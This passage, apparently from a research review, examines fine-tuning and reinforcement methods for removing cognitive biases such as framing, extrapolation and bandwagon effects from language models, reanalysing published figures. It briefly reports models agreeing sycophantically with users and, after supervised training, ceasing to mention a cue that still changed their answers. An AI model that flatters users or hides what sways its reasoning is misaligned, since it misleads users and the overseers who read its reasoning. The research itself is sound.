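P and Q are the model's probabilities for the two programmes in the gain and loss versions, M is their average, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in the anchoring study. If a model chose the certain option with probability 0.9 in the gain version and 0.3 in the loss version, the penalty would be about 0.21, and it would fall to zero if the two probabilities matched.

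Test material also exists. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) varied the population size, the fraction saved and the order of the options in the disease problem. Such variations could supply thousands of training pairs, but new numbers in the same story would test little more than transfer within a template. A harder test would use the other scenarios of Chandramouli and Gernand. A researcher could train a model on the disease and reserve fund problems, then check whether its answers to the storm and wildfire problems still changed with the wording. No such test on unseen scenarios seems to exist.

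### Why consistency is a weak target

The penalty in the formula is zero whenever the two sets of probabilities match, so a model can avoid it by always choosing the certain option, always gambling or choosing at random with equal odds. A reward for giving the same answer twice has a similar weakness, because a model that always picks the certain option earns it every time without comparing the outcomes.

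Two altered versions of the disease problem reveal such shortcuts. Both keep the gamble, with its one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but change the outcome of the certain programme. In the first version, all 600 people die under that programme, so the gamble is better whatever one thinks about risk. In the second, nobody dies under the certain programme, so it is better than the gamble.

| How the model chooses | 200 saved for certain | 400 die for certain | All 600 die for certain | Nobody dies for certain |
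|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual framing effect | Certain | Gamble | Gamble | Certain |
| Always certain | Certain | Certain | Certain (wrong) | Certain |
| Always gambles | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble (wrong) |
| Compares outcomes cautiously | Certain | Certain | Gamble | Certain |

The model with the framing effect gets both altered versions right. Training that made it always choose the certain option would remove the inconsistency in the original pair but cause a worse mistake elsewhere, and the model would pass a test that used only the original pair.

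Models can move towards choosing the same option in both versions even without training. Chandramouli and Gernand let models read up to four cards with more information about the options. GPT-4.1 then chose the certain option 96% of the time in the loss version and, as before, 100% of the time in the gain version, which cut the gap between the versions from 62 points to 4. Most of the added details counted against the gamble, so the model may have become consistent because it had new reasons to choose the certain option, while remaining just as sensitive to the wording.

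A model that makes the same choice in both versions may still be sensitive to the wording. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, which returns a choice and a probability for each option. On the original framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in 100% of gain versions and 97% of loss versions. In the human study, the share of people choosing it fell from 72% to 22%. Yet Jev's average probability for the gamble was 34 points higher in the loss version, rising from about 5% to about 40% by its reported confidence. A slightly more attractive gamble could push the gamble's probability above 50% in the loss version but not in the gain version, and the framing effect would then reappear in Jev's choices.

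On an edited problem, Jev chose the certain option all 1,000 times, but the loss wording lowered the probability it gave the gamble by about 11 percentage points. The effect had reversed direction, which again wasn't visible in its choices. A penalty on differences in probability would detect both effects, but a reward for matching choices would miss them almost entirely.

A better test would vary how many people the certain option saves and find the number at which the model starts to prefer it to the gamble. Suppose this threshold is 120 people in the gain version and 260 in the loss version (both numbers are invented). The framing effect is then 140 lives, even though the model makes the same choice in both versions when the certain option saves fewer than 120 people or more than 260. Successful training would bring the two thresholds together without requiring any particular attitude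 to risk. A model that always chose the certain option would have no threshold, so it couldn't pass.

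## Extrapolation: fine-tuning on rational forecasts

A forecaster with extrapolation bias gives recent values too much weight and expects a rise or fall to last longer than it will. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) reports this bias in ChatGPT's stock forecasts, even though ChatGPT-4 could name and define it when asked what mistakes investors make. The paper argues that such biases will be hard to remove completely because models learn them from their training data.

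Extrapolation is in one respect easier to train against than anchoring and framing, because trainers who generate a series of numbers themselves can calculate the best possible forecast and use it as the training answer. In a 2026 study, finance researchers used this method to fine-tune the open model Qwen3-32B with LoRA. They also trained it on real stock returns, using the returns that followed as the training answers because nobody knows the best forecast for real stocks.

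### Series with a known persistence

Each simulated series follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = ρxₜ + εₜ₊₁

Each value is the previous value multiplied by a constant ρ, called the persistence, plus a random shock ε with a standard deviation of 20. If ρ is 0, the previous value doesn't affect the next. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent. The researchers used persistences of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

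Nobody can predict the shocks, so the best forecast is ρxₜ for the next value and ρ²xₜ for the one after. Suppose the persistence ρ is 0.4 and the last value is 30. A rational forecaster predicts 12, then 4.8. A forecaster who over-reacts and treats the persistence as 0.8 predicts 24, then 19.2.

The design comes from a 2023 experiment in which about 207 people saw 40 past values on a graph and forecast the next two, then repeated this for 40 rounds. Qwen received the 40 values as numbers, from which it had to infer the series' persistence, and gave its forecasts as changes from the latest value.

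### Forecast errors and revisions

In each round, the model forecasts a value that it already forecast one round earlier. The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the actual value minus the new forecast. The researchers then fitted a line through the errors and revisions:

error = a + b × revision

In the example, suppose the value before 30 was 0, so both forecasters had expected the value after 30 to be 0. The rational forecaster revises up by 12, and the next value is 12 on average, so the average error is zero. The over-reacting forecaster revises up by 24, which is 12 too high on average, so the average error is −12 and b = −12/24 = −0.5. A rational forecaster's b is zero, and a negative b means over-reaction.

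The researchers trained Qwen on many observations from other series with the same six persistences, using the rational forecasts as answers. They tested it on 1,248 forecasts at each persistence. The table also gives the spread (standard deviation) of the model's forecasts for the next value. The last column gives the spread that rational forecasts would have, calculated from the rule for the series.

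| Persistence | b before | b after | Spread before | Spread after | Rational spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.073 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.059 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.068 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.045 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.003 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.027 | 164.3 | 157.1 | no fixed value |

Before training, all six coefficients were significantly below zero. After training, all six were still slightly negative, but none significantly so. At zero persistence, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.02, so some over-reaction may remain.

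Prompts reduced the bias much less than fine-tuning did. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor left b at −0.472 for series with no persistence and −0.255 for random walks. A paragraph that described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it left b at −0.438 and −0.150.

Stronger models may not need this correction. Bini and colleagues ran a version of the same experiment and found that large, advanced models made mostly rational forecasts, while smaller models showed the human bias. Giving the models detailed information about how the series was generated could make their forecasts more biased.

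### How much the forecasts improved

Before training, Qwen's forecasts varied about as much as the series themselves, as they would if the model mostly predicted no change from the latest value. Always predicting no change would give a b of −0.5 at zero persistence, close to Qwen's −0.456. The prompt may have encouraged such forecasts by asking for a change rather than a value. On a random walk, however, predicting no change is the best forecast and gives a b of zero, so Qwen's −0.260 there before training needs another explanation.

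After training, the spread was close to the rational one wherever that can be calculated. It fell most at zero persistence and hardly at all on random walks, where a rational forecast gives the latest value full weight. The model therefore learned more than a general rule to react less. Such a rule would do harm in some settings, because *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models over-react when a series is stable but under-react when its changes tend to last.

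The coefficient is a poor guide to the size of the improvement, because it also depends on the older forecasts, made two steps ahead. At zero persistence, if the old and new forecasts are uncorrelated,

b = −s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ is the spread of the new forecasts and s₂ that of the old ones. The published spreads give −0.44 before training and −0.10 after, near the coefficients in the table. But erratic two-step forecasts increase s₂ and push b towards zero. The fine-tuned model's two-step forecasts had a spread of 12.1 and an average of 6.0, when all of them should have been 0. (The original model's had a spread of 21.2 and an average of 3.0.) If training had made them as steady as the one-step forecasts, b would have been about −0.5, slightly worse than before training, although the forecasts would have been better.

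The fall in spread from 18.9 to 4.0 is better evidence, and it shows a large correction for the next value. The two-step figures show a much less complete correction for the value after that.

### Stock returns

For the second test, the researchers gave Qwen the recent monthly returns of large US companies in the S&P 500 index and asked for the next month's return. They removed names and dates so the model couldn't recall what had happened. They trained it on returns from 2001 to 2011, used returns from 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 51,724 company-months from 2016 to 2024.

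Extrapolation was measured by regressing the forecasts on the returns of the previous twelve months. A weight of 0.394 on the latest month means a return 10 percentage points higher in that month raises the forecast by about 3.9 points.

| Forecasts | Weight on latest month | Weight on month before |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.394 | 0.111 |
| "Rational investor" prompt | 0.430 | 0.138 |
| Warning about extrapolation | 0.234 | 0.070 |
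| Fine-tuned model | −0.120 | −0.062 |
| Actual returns, for comparison | −0.048 | −0.020 |

The fine-tuned model predicts that a stock that has just risen will do worse next month. The researchers describe the bias as corrected and say that the model has learned the weak tendency of monthly returns to reverse. Actual returns did tend to reverse in the test years, though the −0.048 isn't significant at the 5% level. The model's weight is two and a half times as large, which is a mild over-correction but far closer to the truth than +0.394. Reversals may have been stronger in the training years.

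Two more of the study's figures show that the success was limited. Before training, stocks with higher forecasts went on to have slightly lower returns. After training, they had higher returns, but a forecast one percentage point higher went with a return only 0.14 points higher, compared with a full point for a rational forecaster. The differences between the model's forecasts were therefore still about seven times too large. The average forecast also rose from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average return, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year. This new optimism doesn't show up in the regression on past returns, because the regression removes the average level of the forecasts.

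The negative weight in the stock experiment is better described as a newly learned rule about this market than as a corrected bias. The training answers were actual returns, so a model could lower its training loss by learning to predict a little less after a rise, without getting any better at weighing evidence. That rule would be wrong in a market where recent winners keep rising. A test could give the model some histories in which returns tend to reverse and others in which they tend to continue, and check whether the weight changes sign. The simulated series did something like this, because their persistence varied and the model had to adjust to it, but the stock experiment did not.

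### How far the correction was tested

In both experiments, the test prompts had the same structure as the training prompts but used new numbers, so they tested transfer within a template, to the same degree as the penguin syllogism. The stock test required slightly more transfer because the learned rule also had to work in later years.

The study reports no test with a differently worded question or another kind of series. The researchers also did not apply the model trained on simulated series to stocks, or the reverse. They could have tested a different wording by asking for the next value instead of the change, since the original model's errors may have come partly from being asked for the change.

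Another simple test would use series with a nonzero average. All the simulated series fluctuate around zero, so multiplying the latest value by the right fraction always gives the right answer. If a series instead fluctuates around 100, has a persistence of 0.4 and has just reached 130, the rational forecast is 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 112, but a model that had learned only to multiply would answer 52. Series with a steady trend would test for overcorrection, because their recent rise does continue and a model trained against extrapolation might wrongly expect it to stop.

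The researchers call their method "low-cost and generalizable". Two separate successes give some support to "generalizable" if it means that others can repeat the procedure wherever they have suitable training answers. But the experiments provide no evidence that a model trained once will forecast better in a new setting.

### Imitating a Bayesian assistant

Researchers have tested transfer more widely in a related kind of training, which teaches models to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that current models generally violate the rule when they update on evidence in a prompt.

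In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one and learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model isn't told the user's preferences, which are one of 624 possible sets.

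A small program, the Bayesian assistant, gives the best answer that the evidence allows. It starts with all 624 sets equally probable and updates them after each choice:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) × P(preferences)

If the user picks a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one, that choice rules out any set of preferences that would have led to the fast flight. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model to copy the assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses, and another on the flights that users wanted. They then tested both on hotels and on a web shop with real products, neither of which appeared in training. The table shows accuracy in the final round.

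| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, true choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B, true choices | 62% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, Bayesian guesses | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 37% | 36% | 43% |
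| Qwen 2.5 7B, true choices | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian guesses | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The Bayesian assistant itself reached 81% on flights. Training on its guesses worked better than training on the true choices in every column, even though the guesses are often wrong. The guesses always follow from the evidence so far, whereas a model trained on the true choice in the first round, when nobody can know what the user wants, has to imitate an answer that the evidence doesn't support. The forecasting study also used both kinds of training answer, rational forecasts for the simulated series and actual outcomes for stocks, but never compared them on the same task.

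The hotel task has almost the same structure as the training task. It keeps price as a feature and replaces the other three with distance to downtown, rating and amenities. The web shop differs more, because its products come with long descriptions and users want things like a machine-washable shirt. The gains carried over to both, though models trained directly on shopping data did even better at shopping. Qwen gained 26 points on shopping from training on rational forecasts and 23 from training on true choices instead. Much of its improvement there may therefore have come from practice at using feedback over several rounds.

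The fine-tuned models also worked for flights with two to eight features instead of four. With 500 human participants as users, the fine-tuned models improved from round to round, unlike the original models. But the original models started well because most people like cheap flights, and the Bayesian versions ended up ahead of them in only some model families.

This training transfers more widely than any other described so far, but it corrects under-reaction to new evidence, whereas extrapolation is an over-reaction to it. The original models under-reacted in that they barely improved after the first round. Nobody seems to have checked whether the flight-trained models over-react less to a run of numbers.

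In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the fine-tuned Gemma's internal representations, testing only on flights. Its answers matched the assistant's 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The estimate of the user's preferences that they extracted from its middle layers was also closer to the assistant's. When they transferred this estimate to the version trained on true choices, that version matched the assistant more often, though still less often than the Bayesian version. So the training changed how the model tracks preferences as well as which answers it gives.

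### Tasks with a different structure

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), a different team from the one in the SemEval contest, found no such transfer in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*. They also trained a model to imitate a Bayesian program, but this program chose its own questions, always picking the one expected to reveal the most. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and three tasks: working out hidden logic circuits, finding the film a user would like best, and guessing a secret word from feedback on its letters.

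The model did well on tasks it was trained on directly. It fully decoded 93% of circuits, up from 0%, and needed 3.4 attempts per word instead of 32. The researchers then trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third.

| Task left out of training | Original model | Trained on the other two | Trained on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully decoded | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% | 34.5% |
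| Attempts per word | 30.6 | 30.0 | 3.4 |

Formatting errors can't explain the failure, because at least 99% of the model's actions were correctly formatted. After training on the other tasks, the model asked worse questions about circuits. Its questions were enough to identify the circuit 46% of the time before training and only 5% after, partly because the trained model kept repeating questions. In another test, the model ranked eight possible questions by how much they would reveal. The version trained on films and words preferred circuit inputs with many ones, a preference that the researchers think suited the opening questions in the other tasks.

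Each version was trained only once, but the gaps are too wide for that to matter much. The results probably differ from those of Qiu and colleagues because the tasks here are less alike. In the flight, hotel and shirt tasks, a model has to watch someone choose, infer what they like and recommend an option. The circuit and secret-word tasks share only the abstract idea of reducing uncertainty, and the model didn't learn that idea from two examples of it.

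Li and colleagues leave open whether training on more kinds of task would help. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that it might. Models that learned to match Bayesian answers about sports also gave better estimates than the original model on unfamiliar kinds of scenario and on questions about healthcare. Training on more domains improved the results again, but those domains included healthcare, so the extra gain on healthcare questions is not evidence of transfer.

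## Majority opinion as a false cue: supervised and reinforcement training compared

Nearly all the corrections described so far used supervised fine-tuning, so we can't tell from them whether reinforcement learning would have carried over to more problems. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained small Qwen3 models with both methods on the same questions. Each question came with a claim about what most people think, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". Psychologists call the tendency to follow such claims bandwagon bias. The training aimed to make models ignore these claims, whereas De Lima and colleagues had used similar wording to make a model more credulous.

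The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that reinforcement learning taught the models to think independently, while supervised training taught them only to sound independent.

### A cue that is right half the time

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, and each has one right and one wrong option. The researchers trained on 4,637 questions in maths, physics, law and chemistry and kept 246 others from the same subjects for validation. The test set has 432 questions in biology, computer science, economics and health.

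In balanced training, the majority claim is right half the time and wrong half the time. If it were always wrong, a model could get every question right by choosing the other option. Qwen3-4B, when trained on claims that were always wrong, kept its original answer 84.2% of the time after a wrong majority claim was added, up from 63.6% before training. But when the added claim was right, it kept its answer only 71.2% of the time, down from 90.4%. The training had over-corrected, making the model less likely to follow the majority even when the majority was right. Balanced training gave 80.0% with wrong claims and 89.7% with right ones.

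The researchers then tested the models with cues absent from training: expert claims ("Field experts recommend option X"), distracting sentences ("The person collects vintage stamps as a hobby") and a swap in the order of the options.

### What the reward pays for

During reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. An answer earns 0.1 for showing its reasoning in a readable format and 1 for being correct. If the majority claim is wrong, a correct answer earns an extra 0.5 and an answer that follows the claim loses 0.5. If the claim is right, a wrong answer loses 0.3 and a correct answer earns nothing extra, so that the model gets no bonus for agreeing.

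| Majority claim | Total for a correct answer | Total for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Right | 1.1 | −0.2 |

A model that always follows the claim is wrong whenever the claim is, so on average it earns (−0.4 + 1.1) / 2 = 0.35. One that always opposes the claim earns (1.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.70. A model that ignores the claim and answers correctly with probability p earns

½ [1.6p − 0.4(1 − p)] + ½ [1.1p − 0.2(1 − p)] = 1.65p − 0.30

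Without a cue, Qwen3-4B answered 66.2% of the validation questions correctly, which would earn it a reward of 0.79. Answering on its own therefore earns it more than either shortcut, and the advantage grows as the model becomes more accurate.

The margin over opposing the claim is small, though, and it disappears if p is below about 61%. Likewise, on a single question, a model that maximises this reward should choose the majority's option only if it is more than 61% sure that the option is right, so when it is unsure, it does better to choose against the majority. Wang and colleagues argue that no strategy based on the cue can earn more than relying on one's own reasoning. That would be true of a reward for accuracy alone, under which following and opposing the claim would both earn 0.5.

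Yet a model trained with a reward for accuracy alone was indistinguishable from the original. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that depends on the cue, the share of answers that stayed the same under wrong majority claims fell from 80.0% to 65.8%. Making the cue useless as a predictor, the principle in the paper's title, was therefore not enough without an explicit penalty for following a wrong claim.

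### Accuracy when the cue is wrong

The table gives Qwen3-4B's accuracy when the cue favours the wrong answer.

| Cue and questions | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, validation | 63.3% | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| Majority claim, unseen subjects | 70.1% | 80.5% | 83.3% |
| Expert claim, validation | 60.5% | 60.2% | 74.0% |
| Expert claim, unseen subjects | 73.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% |
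| Distracting text, validation | 45.9% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Distracting text, unseen subjects | 45.9% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

Reinforcement learning clearly leads in only one row, expert claims on the validation questions. On unseen subjects it leads in all three rows, but by less than five points, which may be noise. The supervised model's test scores are all multiples of 1/128, and some, such as its 82.0% on questions without a cue, are impossible with 432 questions, so the researchers probably tested it on only 128. That gives each of its scores a standard error of about 3.5 points.

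The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning was with the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Supervised training lowered its accuracy on validation questions without a cue from 68.2% to 52.7%, barely better than guessing, while reinforcement learning raised it to 77.1%. On unseen subjects, supervised training lowered it from 84.3% to 52.1%. Supervised training damaged the model's basic ability to answer the questions rather than teaching it a narrow correction.

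The distracting-text results before training look unreliable. With the two versions of this cue, Qwen3-4B scored 78.8% and 45.9% on both the validation and test sets, although its accuracy without a cue differed by 11 points between the sets. One pair of figures may be a copy of the other. In the paper's other experiments, distracting text hardly affected the same untrained model. It kept its answer 96% of the time on medical questions, 91% on HellaSwag (a test of everyday inferences) and 91% on MMLU-Pro questions with ten options, compared with 41% here. The paper's highlighted 39-point improvement may therefore be much too large. The comparison between the two trained versions doesn't depend on these figures.

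### How much the models still follow the cue

A model can answer more questions correctly despite a wrong cue simply because it has become better at the questions. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's validation accuracy without a cue by 14.6 points, from 66.2% to 80.8%. Its accuracy with wrong expert claims rose by 13.5 points, so the general improvement could account for all of that increase.

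Some of the general improvement may have little to do with reasoning. The untrained model scored 40.9% on questions without a cue when the researchers told it to resist bias, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Unreadable or unfinished answers probably counted as wrong, and training that rewards a readable format would reduce their number.

As with belief bias, a better measure is the gap between a model's accuracy when the cue is right and when it is wrong. The next table shows this gap for Qwen3-4B in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

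| Cue and questions | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, validation | 8.0 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| Majority claim, unseen subjects | 13.7 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Expert claim, validation | 9.0 | 21.1 | 15.4 |
| Expert claim, unseen subjects | 9.4 | 11.7 | 12.3 |

By this measure, supervised training reduced the influence of majority claims more than reinforcement learning did, and neither method reduced the influence of expert claims. Changes of a few points are within the noise, but the table shows no evidence that resistance to majority claims transferred to expert claims.

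Wang and colleagues instead rely on what they call the robustness rate, the share of answers that stay the same when a cue is added. It counts a wrong answer that stays wrong as a success and a wrong answer that becomes right as a failure. On validation questions with wrong majority claims, the supervised model was more accurate than the reinforcement-trained one (72.4% against 68.7%) but had a lower robustness rate (62.6% against 65.6%). The rate would also need a control in which the model answers the same question twice without a cue, since some answers may change by chance. For expert claims on the validation set, the paper gives the same two rates, 84.9% and 55.3%, for both untrained models, which suggests another copying error.

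In a separate test where all the expert claims were true, they raised the original Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 7 points and the reinforcement-trained version's by 13. The researchers take this as evidence that the trained model still accepts legitimate authority. But they define independence as giving the same answers with and without the cue, and by that definition the trained model had become less independent of experts. It also remained easy to mislead on other benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it answered 85.0% of questions correctly without a cue but only 43.0% with a wrong expert claim, up from 26.5% before training.

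### Did supervised training learn only surface patterns?

The results for expert claims on validation questions fit the researchers' view that supervised training changes only surface behaviour. The supervised model became nine points more accurate without a cue but no more accurate when an expert claim was wrong. The results for distracting text don't fit that view, because the supervised model scored almost the same with the text (75.2%) as without any cue (75.4%), even though its training included no distracting sentences.

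The position of the cue may explain the difference. The researchers put majority claims and distracting sentences after all the options, but put expert claims next to the option they supported. A model that had learned to ignore whatever follows the options would resist the first two and still be misled by expert claims. The researchers acknowledge that the positions differ, and they didn't test expert claims after the options or majority claims beside an option.

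The correction from reinforcement training didn't carry over to changes in the order of the options, which resemble neither kind of cue. On unseen subjects, the reinforcement-trained model was right 90.4% of the time when the correct option came first and 40.9% when it came second, compared with 93.2% and 47.7% before training. The supervised model scored 75.0% in both positions, but its two scores are identical in every such test, so they may be a single average that the researchers entered twice.

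For more direct evidence, the researchers read 50 samples of reasoning from each version. The supervised model wrote that it should judge independently in 89% of its samples, with sentences like "I should not let popular opinion influence my judgment", but checked its answer by calculation or logical steps in only 12%. The reinforcement-trained model checked its answer in 91% of its samples and wrote that it should judge independently in 72%. In one sample, the supervised model rejected the majority's correct answer to a chemistry question without calculating anything.

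The cause may be the training examples rather than supervised training itself. The paper describes them only as "correct reasoning responses". In the published samples, the supervised model's answers repeat almost the same sentences whether the subject is law or number theory, either rejecting popular opinion as a guide or stating that the consensus "aligns with my own analysis". A model would write like this if its training examples followed a template with little reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their explanation suggestive rather than causal because the two methods differed in several ways. A fairer comparison would train the supervised model on full solutions.

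### Bias-augmented consistency training

An older supervised method does use full solutions, which the model writes itself. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) first had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions step by step without any cue. They then added a cue to each question, such as "I think the answer is (B) but I'm curious to hear what you think", and fine-tuned the model to give its original step-by-step answer.

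The method needs only the model's own answers, not correct ones, so it can also preserve mistakes. Because the original answers are fixed, the model can't become consistent by always choosing the same option, as it could with a simple penalty on gain and loss pairs. The cue points to a random option, so it is sometimes right, for the same reason as in the balanced design.

The researchers measured bias as how much more often a model picks a particular wrong option when a cue favours it. GPT-3.5 chose that option 12.5% of the time without a cue and 35.5% when a user suggested it, a difference of 23 percentage points. The researchers tested nine cues, nearly all on question sets not used in training. They also fine-tuned a control model on its own answers to questions without cues.

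| Cue | Before training | Control | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Same question answered wrongly earlier in the prompt | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square that marked right answers in examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Examples that judge bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 |
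| Wrong answer attributed to the model itself | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

On the cue from training, the bias fell by 86%. On the other eight it fell by 37% on average, from 43 points to 27. The control explains part of both figures, since it reduced the bias by 28% and 12%. Compared with the control, the training removed about 81% of the bias on the familiar cue and 28% on the new ones. (An appendix table reverses the rows for the irrelevant fact and the argument, but the accuracies published elsewhere in the paper agree with the order given here.)

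The training transferred to different cues, including some that look nothing like a user's opinion. The effect of a black square, which doesn't suggest an answer in words, fell from 52 points to 21. The effect of an argument for a wrong option hardly fell, perhaps because the model copies the argument's faulty steps and not just its conclusion. Training did no better than the control at reducing the effect of the order of the options. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompt contains no text that the model could learn to ignore. That explanation would also fit the result for swapped options in the Qwen3 experiment.

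### Variety in wording

The training used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, placed it at different points in the prompt, and included a negative version ("I don't think the answer is..."). With only one version, the reduction on new cues was 20% instead of 37%. Varied wording seems to have kept the model from just learning to ignore one particular sentence. The Qwen3 experiment also varied its wording, with 24 templates for majority claims, but always put them in the same place in the prompt.

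The correction did not make the model's answers more consistent when the researchers reworded the questions. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how much the answers varied by their entropy, which is zero if all ten agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control. A model can therefore learn to ignore an added opinion while remaining just as sensitive to how the question is phrased, so this training probably would not correct framing effects as well.

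All the cues in the transfer test favour wrong answers, so the test can't detect a model that has started to avoid whatever a user suggests. The one hint of over-correction is a drop in accuracy, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

### Where the training answers come from

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the same method to newer models to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. After training, Gemma 3 27B avoided a user's wrong suggestion on 79.5% of questions, up from 67.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 86.0% to 89.2%. The tests used new questions with the same kind of cue, so they don't show whether the correction carries over to other kinds of cue.

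The researchers also trained Gemini on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model. Gemini's accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic. When it was trained on its own answers instead, its accuracy was 89.1%. Poor example answers can cause the kind of damage seen in Qwen3-1.7B, even when the method is otherwise the same. This doesn't establish that poor answers caused the damage to Qwen3-1.7B, but it is a good reason not to blame supervised training in general.

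Researchers have since tried training models to keep their internal states consistent, instead of their words. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), one version trains the model to distribute its attention over the shared text the same way with and without the cue. Averaged over five models, this left 1.9% of the original bias on held-out cues. A version that matches other internal states left 19%. Both did substantially better than the 2024 method. The measure subtracts one rate from another, so an average near zero could include some over-correction that offsets remaining bias.

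### A second comparison with reinforcement learning

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2024 method with a reinforcement version. Both methods trained the model to match its own behaviour without a cue, so this comparison is fairer than the one with Qwen3.

The reinforcement version samples 128 answers to a question with the cue and 128 without it. It then rewards answers that bring the two rates of choosing the cue's option closer together:

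reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (choice − rate with cue)

The choice is 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the cue's option 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Once the two rates match, both rewards are zero, so the reward doesn't train the model to oppose the cue.

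The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B with arguments for a wrong option as the cue, then tested them on much harder questions with that cue and five others. Supervised training reduced bias on the trained cue more than reinforcement learning did. On the other cues, the two methods did equally well for Llama, but only reinforcement learning reduced the average bias for GPT-OSS. Supervised training failed there mainly because it made the model more likely to defend a wrong answer attributed to it earlier in the conversation. That was the only cue spread over several turns, so the result is some evidence for reinforcement learning but a narrow basis for a general claim about the two methods. Researchers still dispute how they compare.

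Reinforcement training needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for supervised training, but the model had to generate more than 16,000 answers to those 64 questions.

After supervised training, both models were less likely to mention the cue when it still changed their answer. The example answers came from prompts without a cue and never mentioned one, so the training penalised any mention of it. Reinforcement training scored only the final choice. It didn't significantly reduce such mentions on any of the new cues, although it did for GPT-OSS on the trained cue. A supervised correction can therefore make the remaining bias harder to notice in the model's reasoning.

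## Famous puzzles and their altered versions

The test items from psychologists' best-known demonstrations of bias have been online for years, usually next to the correct answer and an explanation of the common mistake. Large models have probably been trained on these classic items many times, though mostly not in a deliberate attempt to remove a bias. This provides a natural experiment in what a model learns from repeated exposure to the right answer.

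Altered puzzles can test whether a model that correctly answers a famous puzzle can also reason about it. If changing a word makes the famous answer wrong and the model still gives it, the model has learned the answer without learning when it applies. But these tests can't show how well targeted fine-tuning works. Outsiders rarely know how often a puzzle appeared in a model's training data, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than their exposure to puzzles. The web also repeats a famous puzzle in nearly the same words, while a fine-tuning set usually contains many different items. Failures on altered puzzles therefore point to a risk of narrow training, but they don't measure how often such training causes these failures.

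The same exposure makes classic puzzles poor tests of bias, because a model may recite a memorized answer. New questions help, but *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* argues that even these may count as contaminated if they are minor variations on a task in the training data. It adds that people's scores on such tests also depend on what they have seen before, so there is no obvious standard for how new a question has to be.

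### The cognitive reflection test

The cognitive reflection test consists of short questions that invite a quick but wrong answer. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem. Another describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, then asks when it covered half the lake. The quick answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

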